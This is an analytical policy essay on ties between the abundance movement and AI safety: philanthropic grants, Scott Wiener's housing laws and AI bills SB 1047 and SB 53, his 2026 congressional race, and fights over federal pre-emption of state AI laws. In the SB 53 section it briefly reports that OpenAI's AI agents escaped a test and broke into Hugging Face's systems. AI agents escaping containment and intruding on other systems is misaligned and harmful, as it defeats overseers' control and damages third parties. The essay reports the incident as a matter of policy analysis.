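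### Grantees that work on both subjects

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, is the largest abundance grantee that also works on AI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress*, IFP received a founding grant of $2,215,000 in October 2021 for research and advocacy on subjects such as immigration and science policy. In 2023, Open Philanthropy granted it another $9,341,660 over three years. Both grants came from the innovation policy program, not the AI risk program, although IFP has an AI team and wants faster permits for the power plants and data centers that AI needs.

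Speculative Technologies, a smaller group that trains people to lead ambitious research programs, received $250,000 from Open Philanthropy under innovation policy and $500,000 from its AI risk program for leadership training.

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology-friendly think tank on the right, co-hosted the Abundance 2025 conference. Unlike IFP's grants, however, the ones on record for FAI are labelled as AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave FAI $552,500 for AI safety policy in 2023. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* lists a further $423,500 in July 2024 and calls it an "exit grant", meaning that the support was ending, but gives no reason.

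The New Republic adds a fourth example, The Argument, a young magazine sympathetic to abundance. Its backers include Open Philanthropy, Arnold, Collison and Emergent Ventures, and it has published several articles critical of the AI boom.

### The case for paying for both

In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Berger and Oehlsen justify funding both causes by pointing to what markets and governments fail to supply. A company that makes a discovery captures only part of its value, because others can use the idea too. They cite an estimate that each dollar spent on research and development returns about $14 to society. People who would move into a new apartment building can't vote in the city that blocks it, because they don't live there yet. Markets also supply too little protection from an AI catastrophe. Everyone would benefit from it, so no company can charge enough for it, and a company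 that slows down to be careful may lose to one that doesn't.

By the same reasoning, they see no need to pay for faster AI, since investors already do. Berger and Oehlsen expect the median outcome of AI to be good, probably very good. They spend most of their AI money on preventing the worst outcomes because those are so bad, because companies neglect them, and because even a large philanthropy is tiny beside the industry. Someone could accept this argument about where an extra dollar does the most good and still hope that AI develops quickly, so we can't infer from the two grant programs how fast the funder thinks AI should develop.

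Berger and Oehlsen also argue that safety helps technology advance. They cite the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which set off a public backlash and helped discourage new nuclear projects in the United States for decades. I'm not sure how well this example supports their argument, and they seem unsure too, because later in the same essay they cite nuclear power as a case of safety concerns going too far. The accident is a good reason to prevent early disasters, but it doesn't help anyone decide how heavy the rules should be.

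Berger and Oehlsen are most concrete about a conflict in biology. The abundance fund pays for metascience, the study of how to fund and conduct research better. Faster biology should produce medicines sooner, but it could also make it easier to engineer a pandemic. Matt Clancy, who runs the fund, had found in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* that, leaving aside unlikely but enormous catastrophes, the benefits of science far outweighed the harms that forecasters expected. His colleagues in biosecurity think those forecasts badly underestimate the danger. They compromised by reserving about 20 percent of the metascience money for work that also helps biosecurity. Berger and Oehlsen believe this makes the whole portfolio a net benefit to biosecurity, but they offer no calculation.

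They describe no similar offset for AI, where the abundance fund has its own conflict. It supports advocacy for high-skilled immigration, partly so that the United States and other productive democracies can attract the best AI talent. Some of the people who come will work on safety, while others will make AI models more powerful.

### Who decides

Until the summer of 2026, different people ran the abundance and AI policy grants. Clancy led the abundance fund, first on an interim basis and then, according to Open Philanthropy's *Announcing the New Leader of Our Abundance and Growth Fund*, after winning a competitive search. Luke Muehlhauser's team handled US AI policy. On July 9, Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney would oversee both. Watney had co-founded IFP and managed its AI work. He now oversees the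 fund that took over the program behind IFP's grants. Clancy, who still directs that fund, is a former IFP colleague of his.

Decisions about individual grants remain fairly decentralized. Technical AI safety has its own team, where a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving compares housing with AI at the level of budgets, not grant by grant. In his annual letter, Berger describes a long-standing aim that an extra dollar should do about as much good in any of the funds, although he expects to worry less about this as the budgets grow.

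In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney argues that the two subjects belong together, partly because most policy goals depend on officials who can understand a new situation and act on it. A government that can respond quickly when an AI model exposes a weakness in computer security is also more likely to speed up clinical trials for drugs that AI designs. Contacts are also useful across subjects, since a congressional aide who worked on visas one year may be the person whose help is needed on science funding the next. If AI makes analysis cheap, housing, energy and permits will hold the economy back, and the abundance movement already works on all three.

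Watney takes catastrophic risk seriously and wants, among other things, an independent body to investigate AI accidents the way the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. He also thinks a coalition for lasting AI rules may need to offer a hopeful program with visible benefits as well as warnings.

His argument is most useful for explaining why the same people might help both causes, and less useful when the causes conflict. A capable agency can approve a data center in a month or stop a company from releasing a model, and making the agency more capable doesn't determine which it should do.

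### The dispute among effective altruists

When the abundance fund launched, some effective altruists wondered what it had to do with them and why it would spend money in one of the richest countries in the world. One commenter thought it was unclear whether faster science was good at all and would have preferred to fund protective technologies first. Others asked whether the grants could do as much good as buying malaria nets.

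Berger answered that his organization compares the value of its grants with that of giving money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. At the time, a grant had to do about 2,100 times as much good per dollar. Ordinary funding for scientific research does about 70 times as much, so an innovation grant had to do about 30 times as much good as ordinary research funding, for example by changing how a large government agency spends its budget. When a questioner found this hard to believe, Berger agreed that the standard was high and skepticism was reasonable, but he thought some grants met it.

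For housing, he put the value of one additional home in a very expensive metropolitan area at just over $400,000. A grant passes if it leads to one more home for every $200 spent, so a $1 million grant has to produce 5,000 homes. New York City estimates that its "City of Yes" rezoning, which one of the grantees campaigned for, will add 80,000 homes over 15 years. A grantee responsible for about 6 percent of those homes would justify a $1 million grant, but it is hard to know whether the grantee's share was that large or close to zero.

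In a second argument, in November 2025, one effective altruist warned that abundance grants exposed the movement to political risk that it could hardly withstand after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of its biggest donors. The commenter said Open Philanthropy had sponsored two contentious conferences that year. When challenged for evidence, they withdrew the claim about one of them, WelcomeFest, a gathering of centrist Democrats. Open Philanthropy had not sponsored it, and the commenter had confused it with Abundance 2025, which had some of the same speakers.

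Coefficient Giving did sponsor Abundance 2025, whose speakers included Charles Lehman, a conservative who had called for "deportation abundance". A defender of the grants replied that any conference that hopes to influence both parties will include people whom many liberals find offensive. Housing reform itself is popular, the defender added, with 74 percent of California voters supporting that year's housing bills in one poll. In a further reply, a critic accepted most of this but worried that think tanks such as FAI, which co-hosted the conference, are probably speeding up the AI race.

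I find that last objection the most serious, because a group that speeds up AI could undo other work the same funder pays for, while an embarrassing speaker does some damage to reputation. Berger and Reid did allow for political trouble in general, limiting the fund to three years partly because, in their experience, political conditions change quickly.

### Whether technology money steers the abundance movement

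On the left, The New Republic and the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, make the opposite complaint, that technology money draws the abundance movement toward the AI industry. Some of the ties are direct. Arnold sits on the board of Meta, which is building data centers and recruited him for his knowledge of energy. The Chamber of Progress, a trade association whose funders include Google, OpenAI and Marc Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, was one of the sponsors of Abundance 2025. The New Republic concluded from the schedule that the conference gave as much time to AI as to housing.

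The Revolving Door Project also lists many quotations, including one in which Derek Thompson hoped that AI's demand for energy could be "the horse that pulls the cart of permitting reform for clean energy". In another, FAI praised Donald Trump's AI Action Plan for adopting many of FAI's recommendations on faster permits.

Alex Trembath of the Breakthrough Institute replied to such charges from the conference stage, saying that abundance was not "astroturfed" because its members had found one another without donors bringing them together. This does little to answer the charges, since people can meet on their own and still depend on a few rich backers. Marshall Kosloff, the conference's master of ceremonies, has recalled being asked about the movement's position on AI and answering, "We want nothing to do with that". The New Republic itself acknowledges that abundance thought doesn't require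 enthusiasm for AI.

A better reply is that the groups' views may have attracted the money. Donors tend to pick groups that already agree with them, and Collison and Cowen were calling for faster progress before there was an abundance movement to fund. Someone who wants more power lines will probably want them for data centers too, whoever funds their work. To show that donations change a think tank's positions, a critic would need to find a group that changed its position after a grant, or lost a grant for refusing to. Quotations and seating charts can't show which explanation is right, although AI companies benefit from faster permits either way.

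Coefficient Giving is also a poor fit for the theory that Moskovitz's money is meant to buy the AI industry a friendlier government. Open Philanthropy gave $3 million over two years to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI advocacy group, and another $3 million to the Center for Responsible Innovation, which does research and education on AI policy. Berger told Smith that you don't necessarily want AI companies "regulating themselves", and that experts philanthropy supports now could later work for the regulators. Smith reports that this work has made Coefficient Giving a target for people in the industry who think fears about AI are overblown.

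That defense covers only one donor, not Arnold or the Chamber of Progress. Companies in "the industry" also have different interests. Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favorite of executives at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and expects it to receive much of the money they give away once the company goes public. Berger denies that it is "the Anthropic Foundation". But a funder can annoy some AI companies while its future donors hold shares in another, so the critics would be right to keep watching.

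The grants show that Good Ventures and Berger's staff think both causes are worth funding, and that people such as Watney can move from one to the other. But the recipients may not agree, and Collison's gift to the abundance fund doesn't show that he supports AI safety campaigns. Even a grant for AI safety is weak evidence of what the recipient will later say. FAI had received $976,000 for AI safety policy by July 2024, and a year later it applauded a White House plan to build data centers faster. Its analysts may well see no contradiction, since a person can want data centers built quickly and the models inside them tested carefully.

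## California: Scott Wiener's housing laws and AI safety laws

Scott Wiener, a Democrat elected to the California Senate from San Francisco in 2016, wrote some of the state's most important housing laws and its first AI safety law. Unlike a foundation, which can fund the two causes separately, he needed votes for both. Mostly different organizations helped him on housing and on AI. In November 2026 he won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress, though one of his larger allies on AI backed his opponent.

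Wiener's housing laws take decisions away from city governments. SB 35, from 2017, requires cities that have fallen behind on state housing targets to approve apartment projects that follow the written zoning rules and include some affordable homes. These projects skip the hearings where neighbors used to block them. SB 79, from 2025, allows taller and denser buildings near major transit stops even where local zoning forbids them. The Abundance Network, a political group based in San Francisco, credits SB 35 with more than 18,000 affordable homes, though that count comes from an endorsement.

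### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener began working on AI in 2023. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that he had met San Franciscans who feared that AI models might soon carry out cyberattacks, create bioweapons or go rogue. In February 2024 he introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to work out whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut the model down. The attorney general could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care.

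In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose it and help write it. SB 1047 had three: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth organization; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on incomes and corporate power. The Service Employees International Union supported the bill, as did the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, whose members had gone on strike in 2023 partly over digital copies of performers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who owned an AI company, also supported it. Anthropic did not endorse the bill, but after obtaining amendments it wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

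Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator campaigned against the bill, and OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it. The scientists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng and Meta's Yann LeCun argued that it would hurt research and open models, which anyone can download and alter. Developers of open models worried about being held responsible for what other people did with their models.

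Some of the most damaging opposition came from Wiener's own party. Eight California Democrats in Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill addressed "hypothetical" concerns. Mission Local calls their letter an unusual intervention in a state matter. Nancy Pelosi criticized the bill separately.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in late September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill didn't consider whether a model was used in a risky setting. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections.

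The bill that Newsom signed a year later offers some evidence that he vetoed SB 1047 mainly because of how much it demanded of companies, rather than because it focused on large developers. The later bill also singles out the biggest models, and it adds a test of company size that SB 1047 didn't have, but it demands less of the companies.

### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to report on how to regulate frontier models. Li, a critic of the first bill, was one of the group's three leaders. The group published its final report in June 2025, and the following month Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow its recommendations. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, used the report's slogan, "trust, but verify".

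| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Required, and the company must publish it |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| New liability for harm | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, more for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
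| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The state sets no standard for the plan, so a company can comply with a weak one, but it risks a fine if it publishes a strong one and then ignores it.

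The computing cluster, called CalCompute, is meant to give researchers and start-ups access to machines they could not otherwise afford. SB 53 sets up a consortium to design it, but only once the legislature provides the money.

Wiener scaled back the bill further in its last weeks to satisfy opponents. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists his changes. He dropped audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. He also changed the reporting rules so that companies must report some kinds of incidents only if they result in harm.

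A wider coalition supported the narrower bill. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's political arm. The committee's list of supporters has more than 50 entries, but SAG-AFTRA isn't among them. The list includes AI safety groups such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute, as well as the state labor federation, an ironworkers' council, the University of California, Oakland Privacy, and parents' groups worried about children and media.

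Anthropic's support for SB 53 probably mattered a good deal to the governor, who had said he wanted rules that the industry could accept. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic said that disclosure was better than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and that the bill would write into law what Anthropic and several competitors already did. The San Francisco Public Press reports that Anthropic also gave technical help with the bill, and that Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies.

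TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They argued, as Newsom had in 2024, that small developers can build dangerous models too, and they quoted a report by Newsom's own experts that warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The report did support them on that point, but the argument was an odd one from groups that also wanted lower fines and a 60-day period to correct violations.

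The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that the law protected communities while letting the AI industry thrive. Less than two weeks later he signed SB 79, the transit housing bill.

The concessions on incident reports mattered within a year. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A state official told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Under the law, a loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model only if it happens outside tests designed to bring it out.

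Wiener says that SB 1047, his own bill, would have covered the incident. He is probably right, because its definition of an incident included events that raised the risk of a catastrophe without yet hurting anyone. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the members of Congress who signed the 2024 letter, told Mission Local that they had no regrets, and Khanna still thinks regulation should be federal. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, which is when the break-in happened.

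### Where the housing and abundance groups stood

No YIMBY or abundance organization appears among the supporters or opponents of SB 53. California YIMBY, which had worked with Wiener on housing for years, is absent, as are the Abundance Network, GrowSF and the Institute for Progress, even though the last has an AI team. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments, but this applies only to groups that had already taken a position. None of these four organizations sponsored SB 1047 either, though it is less clear whether any of them sent a letter about it.

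It is normal for a housing lobby like California YIMBY to stay silent on Wiener's AI bills. It has members who joined to legalize apartments, and it would gain nothing by asking them to agree about AI audits. Its silence is still some evidence that the movements have not merged, because supporters of a merged movement would be expected to support each other's bills, at least when the same senator asked them to.

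The Chamber of Progress, which helped sponsor the Abundance 2025 conference, registered its opposition to SB 53. This was the closest thing to an abundance position on the bill, but the group answers to its corporate members, and its sponsorship doesn't mean it represents the attendees' views.

The same division appears in the 2026 campaign. The Abundance Network's endorsement, *Scott Wiener for congress (CA-11)*, calls him the leader that "the Abundance movement needs in Congress" and cites his work on housing and public transit. It doesn't mention AI. His AI laws had made him nationally known by then, so the group presumably left them out because it thought they were irrelevant to its case or might divide its readers.

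GrowSF, which campaigns for more housing and what it calls common-sense government in San Francisco, included one question about AI, data privacy and online platforms in its *Questionnaire for June 2026 Primary Election*, among many about housing, energy, drugs and transit. Wiener answered that AI could improve lives in many ways but also brought risks, from catastrophe to rapid job loss. He described SB 53 as a law that would protect the public and encourage competition.

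When GrowSF asked Wiener for his goals in order of priority, he listed housing, civil rights, mental health care, transit and faster permits, but not AI. GrowSF had asked for goals specific to San Francisco or California, which may partly explain the omission, but AI companies are some of the city's most important employers. Wiener evidently thought this audience would choose a candidate based on other issues.

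### The race for Pelosi's seat

Wiener entered the race in October 2025, before Pelosi announced her retirement. His main rivals were also Democrats. Saikat Chakrabarti, who made a fortune in technology and then worked to move the party to the left, spent nearly $10 million of his own money. Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, had strong support from unions and, from May 2026, Pelosi.

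All three wanted AI regulation, and Wiener's plan wasn't the strictest. According to Mission Local, he wanted a federal version of SB 53 with some of the provisions he had lost in Sacramento, including outside checks that developers meet minimum safety standards. Companies that failed would face large fines, and courts could order them to stop developing a model. Chakrabarti proposed a federal agency that would test models and license companies to train them. Chan doubted that the technology would change as much as people hoped or feared, and mainly wanted to keep it from taking jobs.

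They differed more clearly over data centers. Chan and Chakrabarti supported a moratorium on building them, while Wiener wanted to allow construction on the condition that companies pay for the extra power capacity, cool the buildings with recycled water and generate their own clean electricity.

On housing, Wiener told GrowSF that he wanted the country to build 8 million homes in ten years. His plan included $1.2 trillion for public and nonprofit housing, $10,000 to cities for each new home, and fewer environmental reviews for apartments near transit. Chan had fought the mayor's plan to allow taller buildings in the city's western neighborhoods, part of which she represents. Chakrabarti also wanted to build, but through the federal government, which would start new industries and guarantee everyone a job in fields such as infrastructure and clean energy. He resembles the "Red Plenty" faction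 in Steven Teles's list of abundance factions, and he was also the candidate who wanted to license AI training, so people who favor building evidently differ on how much control of AI they want.

The largest known outside spending for Wiener came from the AI side. In October, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026) reported that Public First Action had put another $3 million behind him, possibly more than Chan's whole campaign had raised. Public First Action supports candidates who want more oversight of AI. It had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had also given hundreds of thousands of dollars in support.

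The Phoenix Project's *The Astroturf Network's Choice* put Wiener's own campaign fund at $5.7 million, more than twice Chan's, and attributed much of it to local technology executives. The group opposes the influence of technology money in the city and hoped Wiener would lose, but it linked the total to federal campaign records.

Wiener's campaign launched an AI chatbot that parodied Chan to draw attention to her record on housing and transit. Pelosi and other Democratic women condemned it, and the campaign withdrew it after five days, according to Head Topics' *Scott Wiener Wins San Francisco Congressional Seat From Nancy Pelosi*.

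California sends the top two candidates in a primary to the November ballot regardless of party. With about half of the June vote counted, SFist's *Wiener and Chan Look Likely to Be Headed to November Ballot* (2026) reported Wiener at 41.3 percent, Chan at 28.6 and Chakrabarti at 14.9. Chakrabarti then endorsed Chan. In November, Wiener led 55 percent to 44 with about 57 percent of the vote counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. Chan conceded the day after the election but expected the margin to narrow significantly.

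The endorsements did not line up with support for either of Wiener's causes, housing and AI safety. The California Federation of Labor Unions had supported his AI bill, SB 53, but within 14 months it backed his opponent, Chan, according to the L.A. Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). The state teachers' association also backed Chan, while AFSCME, another large union, backed Wiener.

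Pelosi said she wanted more women in positions of power, and Wiener had annoyed her by declaring his candidacy before she had decided to leave. Her choice therefore shouldn't be read as revenge for SB 1047.

### One program or two constituencies

Wiener presents housing and AI as parts of one program. In his victory statement, he promised to build "the millions of homes we need" and to make sure that people rather than massive corporations decide what works for the country, "including on AI".

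Wiener's housing and AI safety laws are more compatible with each other than their supporters are. SB 53 doesn't require the licenses or advance approvals that Jason Crawford opposed. It also prevents cities from writing their own rules for frontier models, much as SB 35 and SB 79 override local zoning.

That is consistent with his anger at federal attempts to block state AI laws. On both housing and AI, he is willing to let a higher level of government overrule a lower one if it has its own rule to put in place. At a conference in February 2026, he complained that Washington was telling states to do nothing while doing nothing itself, and said that SB 53 would make a good national standard.

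Still, Wiener's support for both housing and AI safety laws doesn't show that the two causes' supporters have formed a coalition. He has written more than 100 laws, on subjects that include drug prices, net neutrality and prison sentences, and he has tried to let bars stay open until 4 a.m., so many unrelated causes share him as a champion. His career shows that a politician can support both causes and win in San Francisco. Stronger evidence of a realignment would be groups behind one cause working for the other, and the bill lists and endorsements contain little sign of that.

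Some people may belong to both constituencies. San Francisco has many people who work in AI and pay high rents, and an Anthropic employee who gave money to Wiener could have cared about housing, AI safety or both. Donation records and vote totals don't show people's reasons, and many of his supporters told reporters that they simply wanted an effective legislator to take on Donald Trump.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* lists Wiener among ten congressional winners supported by Public First, the network behind the $3 million. The network also supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who had introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. She and Wiener have little in common except an interest in AI rules, so the network would probably have supported him even if he had never written a housing bill.

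## The fight in Congress over blocking state AI laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws as part of President Trump's budget bill. The Senate removed the freeze on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. If it had become law, California could hardly have enforced SB 53. Trump and some members of Congress have since tried other forms of pre-emption, the use of federal power to block state laws. Groups that agree on little else have joined in opposing each attempt.

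### The ten-year freeze

Supporters of the freeze argued that AI companies could not cope with different rules in every state. *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025), a note to clients from the law firm Goodwin, reported that state legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the Senate effort, that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of regulation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the technology investor Joe Lonsdale also backed the freeze, according to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*.

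Cruz wanted to pass the freeze on state AI laws without Democratic votes. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but under the Byrd rule its provisions must be about spending or revenue. He therefore required states to accept the freeze to receive federal grants for AI and broadband. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this backfired because opponents warned that states could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband program as well as the $500 million in new money.

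The opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. The governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wanted to keep their states' power to legislate. Most of the other groups were concerned about particular laws. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online wanted AI companies to remain accountable, and one of them, Megan Garcia, was suing the maker of a chatbot she blames for her son's suicide. The dockworkers' union wanted states to be able to protect workers from automation, and a road safety group wanted to keep state rules for driverless vehicles. On the populist right, Steve Bannon and the activist Mike Davis attacked the freeze as a gift to big technology companies.

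AI safety groups also opposed blocking state AI laws, but no state had yet enacted a safety law for frontier models, so they had few laws of their own to defend. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Coefficient Giving has funded, mainly defended laws on other issues. In a statement included in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, it warned of the threat to children's safety laws and to Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy a musician's voice.

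The ELVIS Act mattered because Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the freeze's most vocal Republican critic. Shortly before the vote, Cruz offered her a compromise that would have cut the freeze to five years and exempted laws like Tennessee's, unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. More than 130 organizations replied that laws written to restrict AI burden it by design, so the exemption might protect few of them. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that Blackburn withdrew from the deal when Cruz refused to remove those words. Her reversal also annoyed committee leaders whose help she needed and made her own bill on children's online safety less likely to pass.

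### How the Senate reached 99 to 1

The result looked close on the night before the vote. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* quotes a reporter who counted three likely Republican votes against the freeze. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so three defections would have produced a 50–50 tie if all 47 Democrats also opposed the freeze. An amendment fails on a tie unless the vice president votes for it, so Cruz could keep the freeze with three Republican defections but not four.

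The Texas Tribune (2025) had already named four Republican opponents of the freeze on state AI laws: Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. Susan Collins of Maine, another Republican, then joined Blackburn and the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in proposing to remove it.

Once it was clear the freeze would lose, its supporters had no reason to go on record for it. Senators voted after 4 a.m., in a session that Republican leaders wanted to finish so they could pass Trump's tax cuts. Cruz voted to remove the provision, though he maintained that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, note that Thom Tillis, the one senator who voted to keep the freeze, opposed the whole budget bill. He was reportedly voting against every amendment on principle,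 so even his vote is weak evidence of his views on AI.

A better estimate of the real opposition to the freeze is the 47 Democrats and at least five Republicans, a narrow majority. Many of the other 47 senators who voted to remove it would probably have accepted Cruz's compromise. The real opponents also disagreed about regulation. Paul, a libertarian, generally wants less of it from any government, while Markey wants more.

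Trump took no specific position in public. In Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, Davis says he texted the president to recommend neutrality, despite pressure from Cruz, Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. Cruz says Trump privately called the compromise terrific.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Later in 2025, supporters of pre-emption tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. That attempt failed too (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The progressive group Demand Progress led a campaign against these early efforts.

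On December 11, 2025, Trump acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. Democrats and some of Trump's populist supporters opposed the order. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that only Congress could override the states.

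Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the administration's campaign had stalled in the courts by June 2026. Lawsuits can still have an effect before a judge rules. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based mostly on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports EPIC's complaint that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. The suits may not have been decisive, because Governor Jared Polis had doubted the original law since he signed it.

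The White House also opposed a bill by a fellow Republican, Doug Fiefia of the Utah House. The bill was much like SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, but it added a child protection plan for popular chatbots. It had cleared a House committee without dissent when the White House told the state senate's majority leader in February 2026 that it was "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia then ran against a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

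### Federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year freeze

The 2025 freeze would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. It would have made the largest AI companies publish safety plans and let licensed auditors check every six months whether the companies followed them. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. In return, states would lose for three years the power to regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them.

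Trahan's office named some of the state laws that the federal rules would override. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data and parts of another on labeling AI-generated content. The federal rules would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Two software and technology trade groups supported the draft. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge objected to its pre-emption of state AI laws (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had led a task force on AI with Obernolte, and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft even as a basis for discussion.

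Demand Progress then organized a letter from more than 130 groups, separate from the 2025 letter of about the same size. The signers included the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), Common Cause, the Consumer Federation of America and the Center for Biological Diversity. Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* quotes their argument that only the states were protecting people from AI, and that the states had passed few regulatory laws and had carefully kept them consistent. CCIA, a computer industry trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but its count covers AI laws of every kind.

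The campaign overstated what the draft would do. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress listed chatbots that flirt with children, pornographic deepfakes and automated decisions about jobs and health care, but many of these are uses of AI, which the draft left to the states. The opponents' better argument was that companies would use the pre-emption clause to challenge all sorts of state laws in court, as a letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states, including Fiefia, predicted. For example, a company that designs a chatbot to keep children talking could argue that its design choices are part of development and so fall under the clause.

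AI safety groups objected that the draft blocked too much state law for what it offered in return. In *Congress Should Do Something*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework so far but "net-negative as written" because it pre-empted so much state law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it gave too little in return for the states' powers.

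### The FRONTIER Act divides the opponents

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the safety part of the draft and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits and reporting incidents. It would preserve state rules on children, procurement and the use of AI.

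FRONTIER also required more of the biggest companies than the June draft did. Under the June draft, auditors would have checked whether a company followed its own safety plan. Under FRONTIER, a company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in development spending over three years would need a licensed outside organization to judge whether the plan was good enough. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

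These changes won over some of the draft's critics. Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced that Public Knowledge now backed the bill because it left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states. Bullock called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. Encode, a sponsor of both of Wiener's AI bills, thought it was meaningfully better than the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less enthusiastic in its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

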